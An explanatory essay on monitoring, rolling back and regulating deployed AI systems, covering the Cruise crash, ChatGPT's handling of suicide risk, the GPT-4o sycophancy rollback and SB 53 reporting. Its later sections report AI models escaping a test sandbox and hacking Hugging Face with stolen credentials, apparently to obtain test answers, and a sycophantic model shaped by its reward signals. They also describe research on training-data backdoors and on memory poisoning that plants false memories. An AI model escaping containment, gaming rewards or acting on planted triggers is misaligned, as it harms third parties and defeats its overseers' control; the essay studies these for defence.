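On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked but ran over her before stopping. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about six metres and injuring her further.

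Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible, because a car standing in traffic can cause another crash or block an ambulance. The software had detected a collision but had not recognised that a person was under the car. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated for Cruise, found that one of the car's cameras had her legs in view the whole time. The firm concluded that an attentive human driver would have known about the impact and stayed put.

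Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that they would stay still after such a collision. That would have prevented the second injury, but a car should not always stay still, since it might have stopped on a railway crossing. The right action depends on the surroundings, and a car that has just failed to perceive something is less likely to judge them correctly. A sensible compromise is for the car to stay still after any possible contact with a person until someone has looked through its cameras, unless the map marks its location as dangerous.

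A chatbot faces a similar problem when a user says that he wants to kill himself. If it ends the conversation, it may leave him alone at the worst moment. If it carries on as before, it may agree with his despair or give him dangerous information. Refusing to discuss suicide and showing him a crisis line number is safer than either, but he may ignore the number. When the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager, sued OpenAI, the company said in court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

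Handing every conversation that shows signs of suicide risk to a person would take a large staff. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 1.2 million of roughly 800 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If each needed half an hour with a counsellor, the company would need 15,000 counsellors spending 40 hours a week in conversation, before counting false alarms.

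The best available design is probably a reduced service that keeps the conversation open. The chatbot would stop any role play, give no information about methods, respond to what the user says, and help them contact a crisis line or someone they trust. Human counsellors could take over the conversations that seem most urgent. OpenAI has moved in this direction by sending some sensitive conversations to models that reason longer before answering. This fallback is meant to be more careful than the model it replaces.

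It is hard to know how well this works. OpenAI reported in 2025 that an updated model followed its guidelines in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. Those figures don't show what happened to the people who received the answers. The guidelines could also be wrong, and a developer would need advice from clinicians and research on users' later wellbeing to find out.

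### How much layers help

Bengio and colleagues argue for "defence-in-depth", which means layering independent safeguards so that if one fails, others can still prevent harm. They compare it to controlling an infectious disease with vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which is completely effective alone. An AI developer might train a model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor conversations. Some safeguards can be outside the AI system, such as controls on the materials needed for a biological weapon.

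There is good evidence that a second layer can help a great deal. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, stopped most of the test attacks that got past the model's refusal training. Dropping the classifiers because their errors might overlap with the model's would have made the system much less safe.

The research on correlated errors suggests that developers should not treat several language models as independent and multiply their miss rates, especially when the models come from the same company. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, raise a similar concern about methods for training models to behave well. They compared seven methods and judged that the ones easiest to adopt share almost all their weaknesses. Their analysis is theoretical, and they describe it as exploratory.

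Most of the measurements come from exam questions, short programs and judgements about sentences, so they do not measure how often real safeguards miss the same attack. The overlap could be larger in practice, because an attacker who gets past one filter can keep adjusting the request until it gets past the others too. If the layers work in different ways, it could also be smaller. For example, a rule in ordinary software that stops the chatbot from opening other people's records does not depend on a model recognising a lie, and a laboratory supplier's check of a customer's identity does not depend on the chatbot.

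More layers also mean more mistaken refusals. If three filters each block 0.5% of harmless requests independently, together they block about 1.5%. Each filter would add computing costs and leave some residents without an answer, so the city should know what each one adds.

A developer can measure how much the safeguards' failures overlap by running the same attacks against each safeguard separately and recording which attacks each one misses. If three safeguards each miss 100 attacks out of 1,000 and their failures are independent, about one attack should get past all three. If 20 do, the developer should find out what those 20 have in common before adding a fourth safeguard.

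## Monitoring, pausing and withdrawing a released system

Users will find failures that no test covered, so developers have to keep watching a system after release and be able to act on what they find. Staff work in a loop in which they record what the system does, notice when something goes wrong, decide how to respond, pause the system or go back to an earlier version, and turn the incident into a new test.

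The city's chatbot would store each question and answer with the time, the model version, its instructions and the web pages it used. If wrong answers began on Tuesday afternoon, these records would help the team tell whether the cause was a new model installed at noon or a web page edited at two.

Alarms can come from complaints, daily staff checks of the chatbot's answers, or a sudden change in how often it abstains. Software can also send the chatbot 20 questions with known answers every hour, which would reveal a broken update at night, when few residents are around to complain. O'Reilly's *What to Do When AI Fails* (2020), a guide to handling AI incidents, says that a model's results can get worse even if nobody attacks or changes it, because the world changes and no longer matches its training data. The guide advises organisations to decide in advance who will respond, and to write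 down how the system normally behaves and what shutting it down would cost.

Chow's rule for abstention also shows when to pause a whole topic. With its threshold of 90%, the city should pause a topic whenever it expects more than 10% of the answers to be wrong. Suppose the rules on housing support changed this morning, and the person on duty thinks there is a 30% chance that the chatbot is still using the old ones. If it is, half of its answers about housing support are wrong, and otherwise 2% are. The expected error rate is 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 2%, or 16.4%, so she should pause housing questions now and investigate afterwards.

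A rollback replaces the whole released version with an earlier one. It is quick only if the city has kept the earlier version complete, with its instructions and filters, and has practised the switch. It does not help residents who have already received wrong advice. Staff can use the log to contact those who were signed in, but can reach anonymous visitors only with a notice on the website. The team should then add the questions the system answered wrongly, and a few dozen rewordings of them, to the tests that every later version must pass.

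### Failures in one conversation and across many

If the chatbot shows a resident someone else's claim, that one conversation proves that something is wrong, so the monitoring system should alert the team at the first case. Other failures appear only in totals. If the chatbot is usually wrong 2% of the time, one wrong answer is unremarkable, and the team needs to know whether the error rate has risen to 4%.

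Suppose staff check 200 random answers a day and raise the alarm if at least nine are wrong. At the usual error rate, they will raise a false alarm about once every 50 days. If the error rate doubles, they have a 41% chance of raising the alarm each day, so they will take about two and a half days on average to do so. By then the chatbot will have given about 500 wrong answers. Lowering the threshold to seven would cut the average wait to about a day and a half, but would cause a false alarm every nine days on average.

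Signs of mental distress among ChatGPT's users are also hard to see in a few conversations. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations after August 2025. It found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. At that rate, an employee who read the conversations of 500 users would probably not find any cases.

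Some harms develop over a long conversation in which no single message looks alarming. Nina Vasan, whose Stanford laboratory helped test OpenAI's GPT-5, said the model was better than its predecessor at detecting mental health problems but could not detect harmful patterns across many exchanges. A monitor that scores each message separately would miss them too.

OpenAI's monitoring in early 2025 looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for distress. One of the first signs of trouble came in March, when people emailed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders to say that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The Times later found nearly 50 people who had had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. Reporters could count only the cases they could trace, so these figures don't show how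 common such crises were or how many ChatGPT caused.

### How many failures happen before withdrawal

The number of failures that a faulty version will cause is roughly

uses per hour × share on the new version × failure rate × hours until withdrawal.

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 uses an hour, a new version fails 0.1% of the time, and the developer needs 15 hours to withdraw it. The new version will fail 750 times before it is withdrawn if it receives 5% of the traffic, and 15,000 times if it receives all of it. Withdrawing it in three hours would reduce these figures to 150 and 3,000.

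The comparison overstates the advantage of the small rollout, because a failure that affects fewer people usually takes longer to notice. If users report one failure in 100, and the team starts work after ten reports, about 1,000 failures will occur before it starts in either case. That takes one hour if everyone has the new version and 20 hours if 5% do. If the team then needs 14 hours to find the cause and withdraw the version, the totals are 15,000 and 1,700 failures. The full release still produces about nine times as many failures as the small rollout, though the simple calculation suggested 20 times. The developer can recover some of the lost advantage by checking the new version's answers more closely than usual.

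### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it because it had made the model sycophantic. A sycophantic model tries to please the user at the expense of honesty or good advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

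OpenAI trains such updates in two steps. It first trains the model on examples of ideal responses. Then it has the model respond to prompts, scores the responses with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and their relative weights affect how the model behaves.

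The April update combined several changes that had looked beneficial when tested separately, including fresher data and better use of memory. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

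An invented example shows how changing the weights can have this effect. A user asks about a poor business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up 30% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.68 to 0.62. At 50%, the flattering one does, at 0.70 to 0.60. Above 37.5%, training makes flattery more likely, even though no one intended this.

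Before releasing the update, OpenAI tested it on fixed sets of questions, called offline evaluations, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their behaviour with that of other users. Those who got the new version seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff called this version HH, and that its users were more likely to come back every day.

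Some of the expert testers who try each model by hand said this one felt slightly off. OpenAI writes that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up an internal chat channel to discuss sycophancy, and one team member said HH had been too eager to validate users. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. Either way, OpenAI had no sycophancy test that an update had to pass, although its published guidelines discouraged sycophancy and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

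OpenAI chose to release the update because users in the trial had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

| April 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | OpenAI starts the rollout |
| Friday 25 | The update reaches all users |
| Sunday 27 | OpenAI concludes that the model is not behaving as it should, and changes its standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 | OpenAI starts a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours |

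Users complained at once about the model's flattery. When one of them asked, as a joke, about opening a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Changing the model's instructions was a sensible first step because it reduced much of the harm before the rollback. But by the time OpenAI acted, everyone on a service with 500 million weekly users had had the faulty version for about two days. The earlier small trial gave little protection because it measured whether people liked the model, and people like flattery.

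The number of users who come back daily is a doubtful measure of success for a similar reason. In an earlier study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which followed 981 people for a month, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since unhappy people may simply use ChatGPT more, but in either case frequent use is poor evidence of benefit.

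OpenAI could have tested the "slightly off" remark by giving 500 bad business plans to the old and new versions and counting how often each one praised them. In OpenAI's defence, the remark was vague, and a company that stopped for every such remark would release very little.

OpenAI published two accounts. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several personalities. Willison (2025) criticised the first as "relatively thin", but compared the second to a good report on a service outage. In the second, OpenAI undertook to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its expert testers, sometimes let volunteers try updates early, announce small updates, and explain the known limitations of its updates. Most importantly, it undertook to treat problems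 with deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even when trial results looked good.

OpenAI has since held back a release, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because of the model's deception. Deception is more dangerous than flattery, so the decision doesn't show that the company would now stop an update merely for being too agreeable.

### When going back is impossible or does harm

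A rollback also restores the faults of the earlier version. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known as GG, which Altman also described as too sycophantic. The company kept GG because it did not want to lose the gains in mathematics, science and coding that GG had brought. It had apparently not built a version with those gains but without the flattery. A developer that puts many changes into one update has to give up all of them when it reverses the update.

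A developer cannot roll back a model's release after publishing its weights, the parameters needed to run a copy of it. OpenAI gave this reason in July 2025 when it delayed its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," Altman wrote, as quoted by Gizmodo. Aidan Clark, a research leader at the company, said, "This one can't be deprecated," as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that developers cannot make users of downloaded models install later fixes. The hours until withdrawal in the exposure formula therefore have no upper limit.

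Developers therefore have to rely more on testing before release. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, published with the models in August 2025, describes how the company imitated an attacker by retraining the larger model for harmful work in biology, chemistry and hacking. The retrained model still did not reach the level that OpenAI classes as high capability. On most tests of biological knowledge, at least one existing open model came close to the retrained version without any retraining. Testing the retrained version gave OpenAI a much better basis for an irreversible decision than testing the model only as released. However, attackers can go on improving their methods for years, and OpenAI cannot change the copies they hold.

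A supplier can withdraw a hosted model, but other products may depend on it. When Anthropic turned off Fable 5 in June 2026, any product that relied on it alone lost its model. Even a replacement that is better overall can break a product whose developers adjusted their instructions to the old model's quirks. The city should keep a second model tested and ready, and should ask its supplier how much notice it will give before retiring a version. Rolling back to an older version can also bring back a security flaw that the newer one fixed, so the team should check what each rollback would undo.

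Users can also become attached to a particular version. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, some users complained that it was colder and felt as if they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. Years earlier, when the companion app Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their chatbots to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. Removing a companion abruptly can therefore hurt the people the change is meant to protect.

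That is a reason to withdraw such a product gradually, with notice and a way to keep old conversations, unless the danger is immediate. It is a weaker reason to keep the product, because the attachment may be part of the harm. Commercial pressure makes this harder to judge fairly. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by year-end.

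### Duties to report incidents

Developers of the most powerful models now have to report some incidents to governments. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, requires them to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers must include the date, a description of the incident, the reason it qualifies, and whether the model was in internal use, according to the text of the law on CounselStack. Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review.

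The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It includes loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and deception by a model that defeats the developer's controls and materially increases catastrophic risk. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The GPT-4o update and the wrong advice from the city's chatbot would probably not have qualified, because neither flattery nor wrong advice is a loss of control or deception aimed at the developer.

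An incident in the summer of 2026 showed how much this leaves out. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters off, in an isolated environment. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected the environment to outside software libraries, and moved from machine to machine until they reached the internet. They then used stolen credentials, among other methods, to break into Hugging Face, apparently to get the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to the test.

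A state official said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, and the law excludes deception in an evaluation designed to draw it out. OpenAI published an account anyway and let outside researchers investigate. But it limited them to 18 days of activity, although it had detected irregular behaviour weeks earlier, in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The public therefore learned a good deal about what the models did but much less about why OpenAI's monitoring failed to stop them.

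In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). California sued OpenAI three months later. The state's attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). No court has yet ruled on his claim.

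The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Office has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But the Act does not make clear how serious an incident has to be before a provider must report it.

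Lawyers and companies have interpreted the reporting duty differently. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required a report that OpenAI filed. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. By October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other companies, and lawyers were disputing the Act's scope (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

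The Office of Emergency Services has a fair point that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. A state office that received thousands of trivial reports might overlook the important one. But regulators need to know about near misses like a break-in at another company by models that had escaped their test environment, before someone gets hurt. A second, lighter duty could require a short confidential report in such cases, with no presumption of fault. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, likewise says California will need to ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks, so a gap in California's definition may spread.

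### What the records have shown

The public has so far learned nothing from the reports filed in California. They are exempt from the state's public records law, and the first anonymised summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. In August 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Most of what is known about that year's incidents came from company disclosures, outside investigators and journalists. Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their models after OpenAI did, but outsiders can't tell whether the other companies had no break-ins to disclose or chose not to disclose them.

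Public databases have the opposite problem, since anyone can read them but the entries are uneven. Researchers and public bodies had recorded at least 1,200 AI incidents by 2020, according to O'Reilly. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news articles and uses AI to label them. Its entry *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* covers the 2025 delay, which harmed nobody. The software labelled 16 of the entry's 18 articles as describing a hazard and another article about the same delay as background information. The last article was about how much water AI uses. A rise in the number of entries in such a database could simply mean that newspapers were writing more about AI.

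### Privacy

Monitoring works better the more conversations staff can read, but users tell chatbots things they would not tell a neighbour. A resident who asks about housing support may mention her illness, her debts and a violent husband. If she believes officials will read this, she may leave out a fact that affects what she can claim, or not ask at all.

How much a developer needs to read depends on what it is trying to measure. If about 0.15% of users show some sign of distress, a developer needs a random sample of roughly 144,000 users to estimate that share to within 0.02 percentage points in 95% of samples. This is fewer than one in 5,000 of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025. Staff or software can examine the sample with names removed, then delete it. The estimate will still be wrong if the software misclassifies conversations. For example, wrongly flagging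 0.1% of the other users would raise the estimate to 0.25%.

If a developer reviews only a sample of conversations, it can miss a person in danger. To avoid this, it has to scan every conversation. OpenAI now does this for signs of suicide and self-harm, and it can alert parents if a child seems to be planning self-harm. The case for scanning is strong when a life may be at stake. But an alert can also reveal a teenager's distress to a parent who is contributing to it, and a system built to detect distress could later be used to search for political opinions or evidence of a minor offence.

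Developers can reduce these risks by having software scan the conversations, letting people read only those it flags, and recording who opened each one. They should also delete ordinary conversations on a fixed schedule. Deletion limits what a thief or a curious employee can find, but it also makes incidents harder to investigate. If the city deleted its logs after 30 days, it could not contact a resident who discovered four months later that the chatbot had given her wrong advice. The city could instead give each resident a copy of her conversation, with the date and model version, and keep only a count of topics and errors.

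## Why these measures weaken when a system learns

Most of these safeguards come from engineering fields where people specify what a system should do and then build it to match. A language model's behaviour comes from its training data instead, which weakens the safeguards even if the developer freezes the model before release. They weaken further if the system keeps changing after release, because people then use a version nobody has tested.

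### What tests of a frozen model miss

The city's staff could read all 120 answers on a fixed menu, but they could not check every question residents could type. If residents wrote only ten-word questions from a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there would be 10³⁰ possible sequences. Even if only one in a trillion made sense, that would leave a billion billion questions.

Ordinary programs also accept more inputs than anyone can test, but engineers can read the code to see which inputs it treats alike. Suppose a program compares a resident's monthly income with a limit of 1,800. If it is right for 1,799, 1,800 and 1,801, an engineer who has read the comparison can be confident about every other income. A language model has no such line of code to read. It may be right for 1,799 and 1,801 but wrong for 1,750, or wrong for 1,799 when the resident writes the number in words.

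*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) points out that an estimate of a model's reliability also depends on the inputs used to test it. It discusses an experiment in which the older model GPT-4 judged 100 plans for stacking blocks. GPT-4 accepted 54 of the 55 valid plans but also 38 of the 45 invalid ones, so it judged 61 plans correctly. At the same error rates, it would have scored about 98% on a test with only valid plans and about 16% on one with only invalid plans. A city that tests its chatbot mainly on easy questions will similarly overestimate the chatbot's reliability.

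When a test does reveal a fault, the developer has no line of code to correct. Someone could fix the typing error in the city's table of rules by changing 180 back to 1,800, and be sure that every other entry was unchanged. A model's wrong answers come from the same very large set of parameters as its right ones. Developers often train the model further on corrected examples, which can disturb its other behaviour.

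A formula with two parameters shows how correcting one prediction can make another wrong. Suppose it predicts how long a claim will take by allowing two weeks for each child and one week for each employer. For a resident with one child and one employer, it predicts three weeks, but the right answer is two. The error does not show which parameter is wrong, so training lowers each by half a week, which corrects the prediction for this resident. But for a resident with one child and no employer, the formula now predicts one and a half weeks instead of the two it correctly predicted before.

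In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues took models that developers had trained to refuse harmful requests and trained them further on ordinary, harmless examples. The models then refused harmful requests less often. A developer who retrains a model to fix one fault therefore has to repeat the tests for all the others.

### Right once and right every time

A model can also answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by testing 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, written in groups of four close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

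The five best models gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

These figures probably exaggerate how unreliable the models are in everyday use, because every question was built from one that at least one model had failed. Mistakes in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers, so a text-only chatbot might do better. But the gap still shows how misleading a single score can be.

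Two chatbots can both score 97%, for example, but fail in different ways. One always fails the same 3% of questions, while the other fails any given question 3% of the time. Staff can find the first chatbot's faults by asking each test question once. If 100 residents ask the second chatbot a question that it passed in testing, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them will get a wrong answer. Tests written after an incident are therefore weak evidence if the team runs each one only once. By the rule of three, the team would need 100 clean runs of the same question to conclude with 95% confidence that the chatbot fails it less than 3% of the time.

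### Test results that go out of date

A test result applies to the version that was tested. If the city's chatbot gives no wrong answers in 3,000 independent trials, the rule of three puts its error rate below 0.1%. But if the chatbot then updates itself every night from the day's conversations, by the next morning residents are using a version that has not been through those trials. One small update probably changes little, so the result is still useful, but the rule gives no way to calculate how useful. To get the same assurance about each new version, staff would have to check 3,000 answers a day in a service that gives 5,000.

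The users who change the system most may also be unlike the rest. Suppose 5% of residents each send twenty times as many messages as any other resident. Out of every 100 residents, five send 20 messages each and 95 send one each, so the five supply 100 of the 195 messages, or about 51%. If the chatbot gives every message equal weight, it will learn more from those five people than from the other 95 together. In general, if a share *f* of users each send *k* times as many messages as the others, their share of the data is

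*fk* / (*fk* + 1 − *f*).

For 1% of users to supply half the data, each would have to send about 100 times as many messages as the average user outside the group. They could supply most of the data on a rarely discussed subject with far fewer messages.

Some heavy users may simply need more help, but hostile behaviour can also be concentrated in a few accounts. Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues (2020) note in *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* that Twitter traced most of its abuse reports to less than 1% of accounts. Many people may report the same post, so this figure does not show how much those accounts wrote.

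### Three ways users change a system

Users can change how a system behaves by three routes.

| Route | What changes | Who is affected | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter updates | The model itself | Everyone who uses the new version | Until the developer corrects or replaces that version |
| Stored memory | Notes and past exchanges that the software adds to later inputs | One user, or many if they share a memory | Until the entry is gone |
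| Live material | Posts, web pages and messages that the system reads as it answers | Anyone whose request leads to that material | As long as the system can find it |

A developer can truthfully call a model frozen while users are changing its behaviour through memory or live material, because only updates change its parameters.

### A few poisoned documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a large amount of ordinary training data does not always cancel the effect of a few bad examples. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. Here the model would write gibberish after the trigger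 and behave normally otherwise.

The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 documents, while 100 were not enough. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text. If the attack had required the same share of the training data at every model size, it would have taken about 5,400 documents in the largest models instead of 250.

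The researchers saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. This time the backdoor made a model answer harmful questions it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well the backdoor worked.

Ordinary tests can easily miss such a backdoor because they are unlikely to include the trigger. However, Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive later safety training. In one experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. Their largest model was also small by current standards, and more complicated behaviour might need more examples.

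The result also limits what can be concluded from the calculation about heavy users. A group may well need a large share of the data to change how a chatbot talks to everybody, but it may need only a fixed number of examples to plant a behaviour that appears only after a rare phrase, however many other people use the system. The figure of 250 comes from documents in a prepared collection, so it may not carry over to a chatbot that learns from short messages.

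### Memories that mislead

Stored memory can do harm even if nobody attacks the system. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant at a medical practice that keeps notes on one patient's diabetes treatment. When another diabetic patient asks about medication, the assistant finds the notes and includes the first patient's details in its reply. In another example, an assistant has summarised severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 to two employees as a range. When a third employee asks what to expect, the assistant promises £20,000.

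To measure the effect, Al-Tawaha and colleagues saved a copy of an assistant's memory after every 200 exchanges and tested the assistant with each copy on the same 40 questions. They also tested the same model without memory. They counted a violation only if the answer was safe without memory and unsafe with it, and if they could trace the unsafe content to something stored.

In two simulated offices, violations generally became more common as the memory grew. They reached 30% to 50% in designs that searched widely through old material, but often stayed at 10% to 20% in a design that kept mainly to recent exchanges. The researchers chose questions that had caused trouble in a trial run, so these rates do not show how often a real assistant would go wrong. A random set of questions produced lower rates but the same upward trend.

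The researchers also tested agents that can open files and run commands. As routine notes accumulated in their memory, the agents became more likely to expose passwords and other credentials during ordinary tasks. This happened with every combination of model and platform, and no agent flagged its behavior as unsafe. GPT-5.4's violation rate reached 10% on one platform and 30% on another, but with only 20 tasks, those rates represent two tasks and six tasks.

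Accumulated experience can also weaken a model's refusals. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a coding agent stored strategies from earlier work and reused them in later tasks. Its refusals of harmful instructions then fell by 45%, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In *MemEvoBench* (2026), unsafe results became much rarer when the researchers removed a contaminated memory.

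An attacker can plant false memories in an assistant. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with documents containing text meant to make an assistant store something untrue about its user. GPT-5.5 stored false preferences and beliefs in 99.8% of trials. For false memories meant to change an agent's later actions, the rates ranged from 6.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 97% for GPT-5.4.

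The researchers then started a new conversation without the document. When the software retrieved the false memory for a related request, the memory steered the agent's actions in 60% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. From reading the document to taking the action, the attack succeeded in 3% to 66% of cases. For unrelated requests, it succeeded in at most 5%. A tester who asked the compromised assistant general questions would therefore probably notice nothing, and by the time the user raised the relevant subject, the document would no longer be in the conversation.

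A memory that stores and retrieves more helps agents with long tasks, but *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that it also gives attackers more opportunities. Pooling memory between users adds another danger, because a search can return another user's entries, as it did in experiments described in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026).

### Grok and the posts it copied

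In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to the software around Grok accidentally brought back outdated instructions on the night of 7 July. One told Grok to understand the tone, context and language of a post and "Reflect that in your response." Another described it as not afraid to offend people who are politically correct.

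xAI experimented with the instructions to find out which lines were responsible. It concluded that they had made Grok put the earlier posts in a thread ahead of its own values. If users had already written hate speech there, Grok reinforced it. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, removed the old code and rebuilt the system around it. The cause was "independent of the underlying language model", according to the statement in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). On this account, users changed what Grok wrote without changing any of its parameters.

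xAI had an interest in blaming a faulty update, and copying cannot explain everything. Engadget reports that some of Grok's replies included Nazi references that nobody had asked for. The instructions themselves also pushed Grok towards provocation. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* adds that they warned Grok against blindly following mainstream opinion or the media. Users supplied the extremist posts, but xAI supplied the instruction to match their tone.

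Grok's output during the episode also affected its answers the following week, with no training in between. Willison (2025) quotes a further xAI statement explaining that the company's new model, Grok 4, had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme.

Testing the model on its own would not have revealed either problem. xAI would have had to test the instructions together with threads full of hateful posts to find the first, and that combination was not hard to think of after Tay.

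### The case for extra care

In 2017, Miller and colleagues argued that ordinary release practice does not suit learning software, which they define as software that changes its program in response to its interactions. Ordinary practice assumes that the code is fixed when it reaches the public, and that some of its developers understand it well enough to trace an error to its cause and send out a correction. Learning software keeps changing after release, and probably nobody on the team understands it as well as developers understand ordinary code. Miller and colleagues conclude that "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse", and make four demands.

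1. Developers should control the environment in which the software first learns, so that it picks up good influences and bad ones stay isolated.
2. Laws should protect the public, and something like the boards that approve experiments on people should review learning software before it meets them.
3. Developers should be exceptionally open about what they do not know about the system.
4. They should do more testing and filtering than for other software, add more safety features, and wait longer before anyone outside the project feels the effects.

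They give Candid as an example of a controlled environment. Software in this social media app learned to classify users' posts but did not write any. If it learned something wrong, it might block a harmless post, but it could not insult anyone in public. There is also good reason to demand review, because the people Tay harassed had never agreed to take part in Microsoft's experiment.

Miller and colleagues describe corrections to ordinary software that fix an error without introducing new ones, but engineers often fail to achieve this. They also say that staff watching Tay on its first day could have kept all of its offensive posts from the public, but Tay posted much too fast for that.

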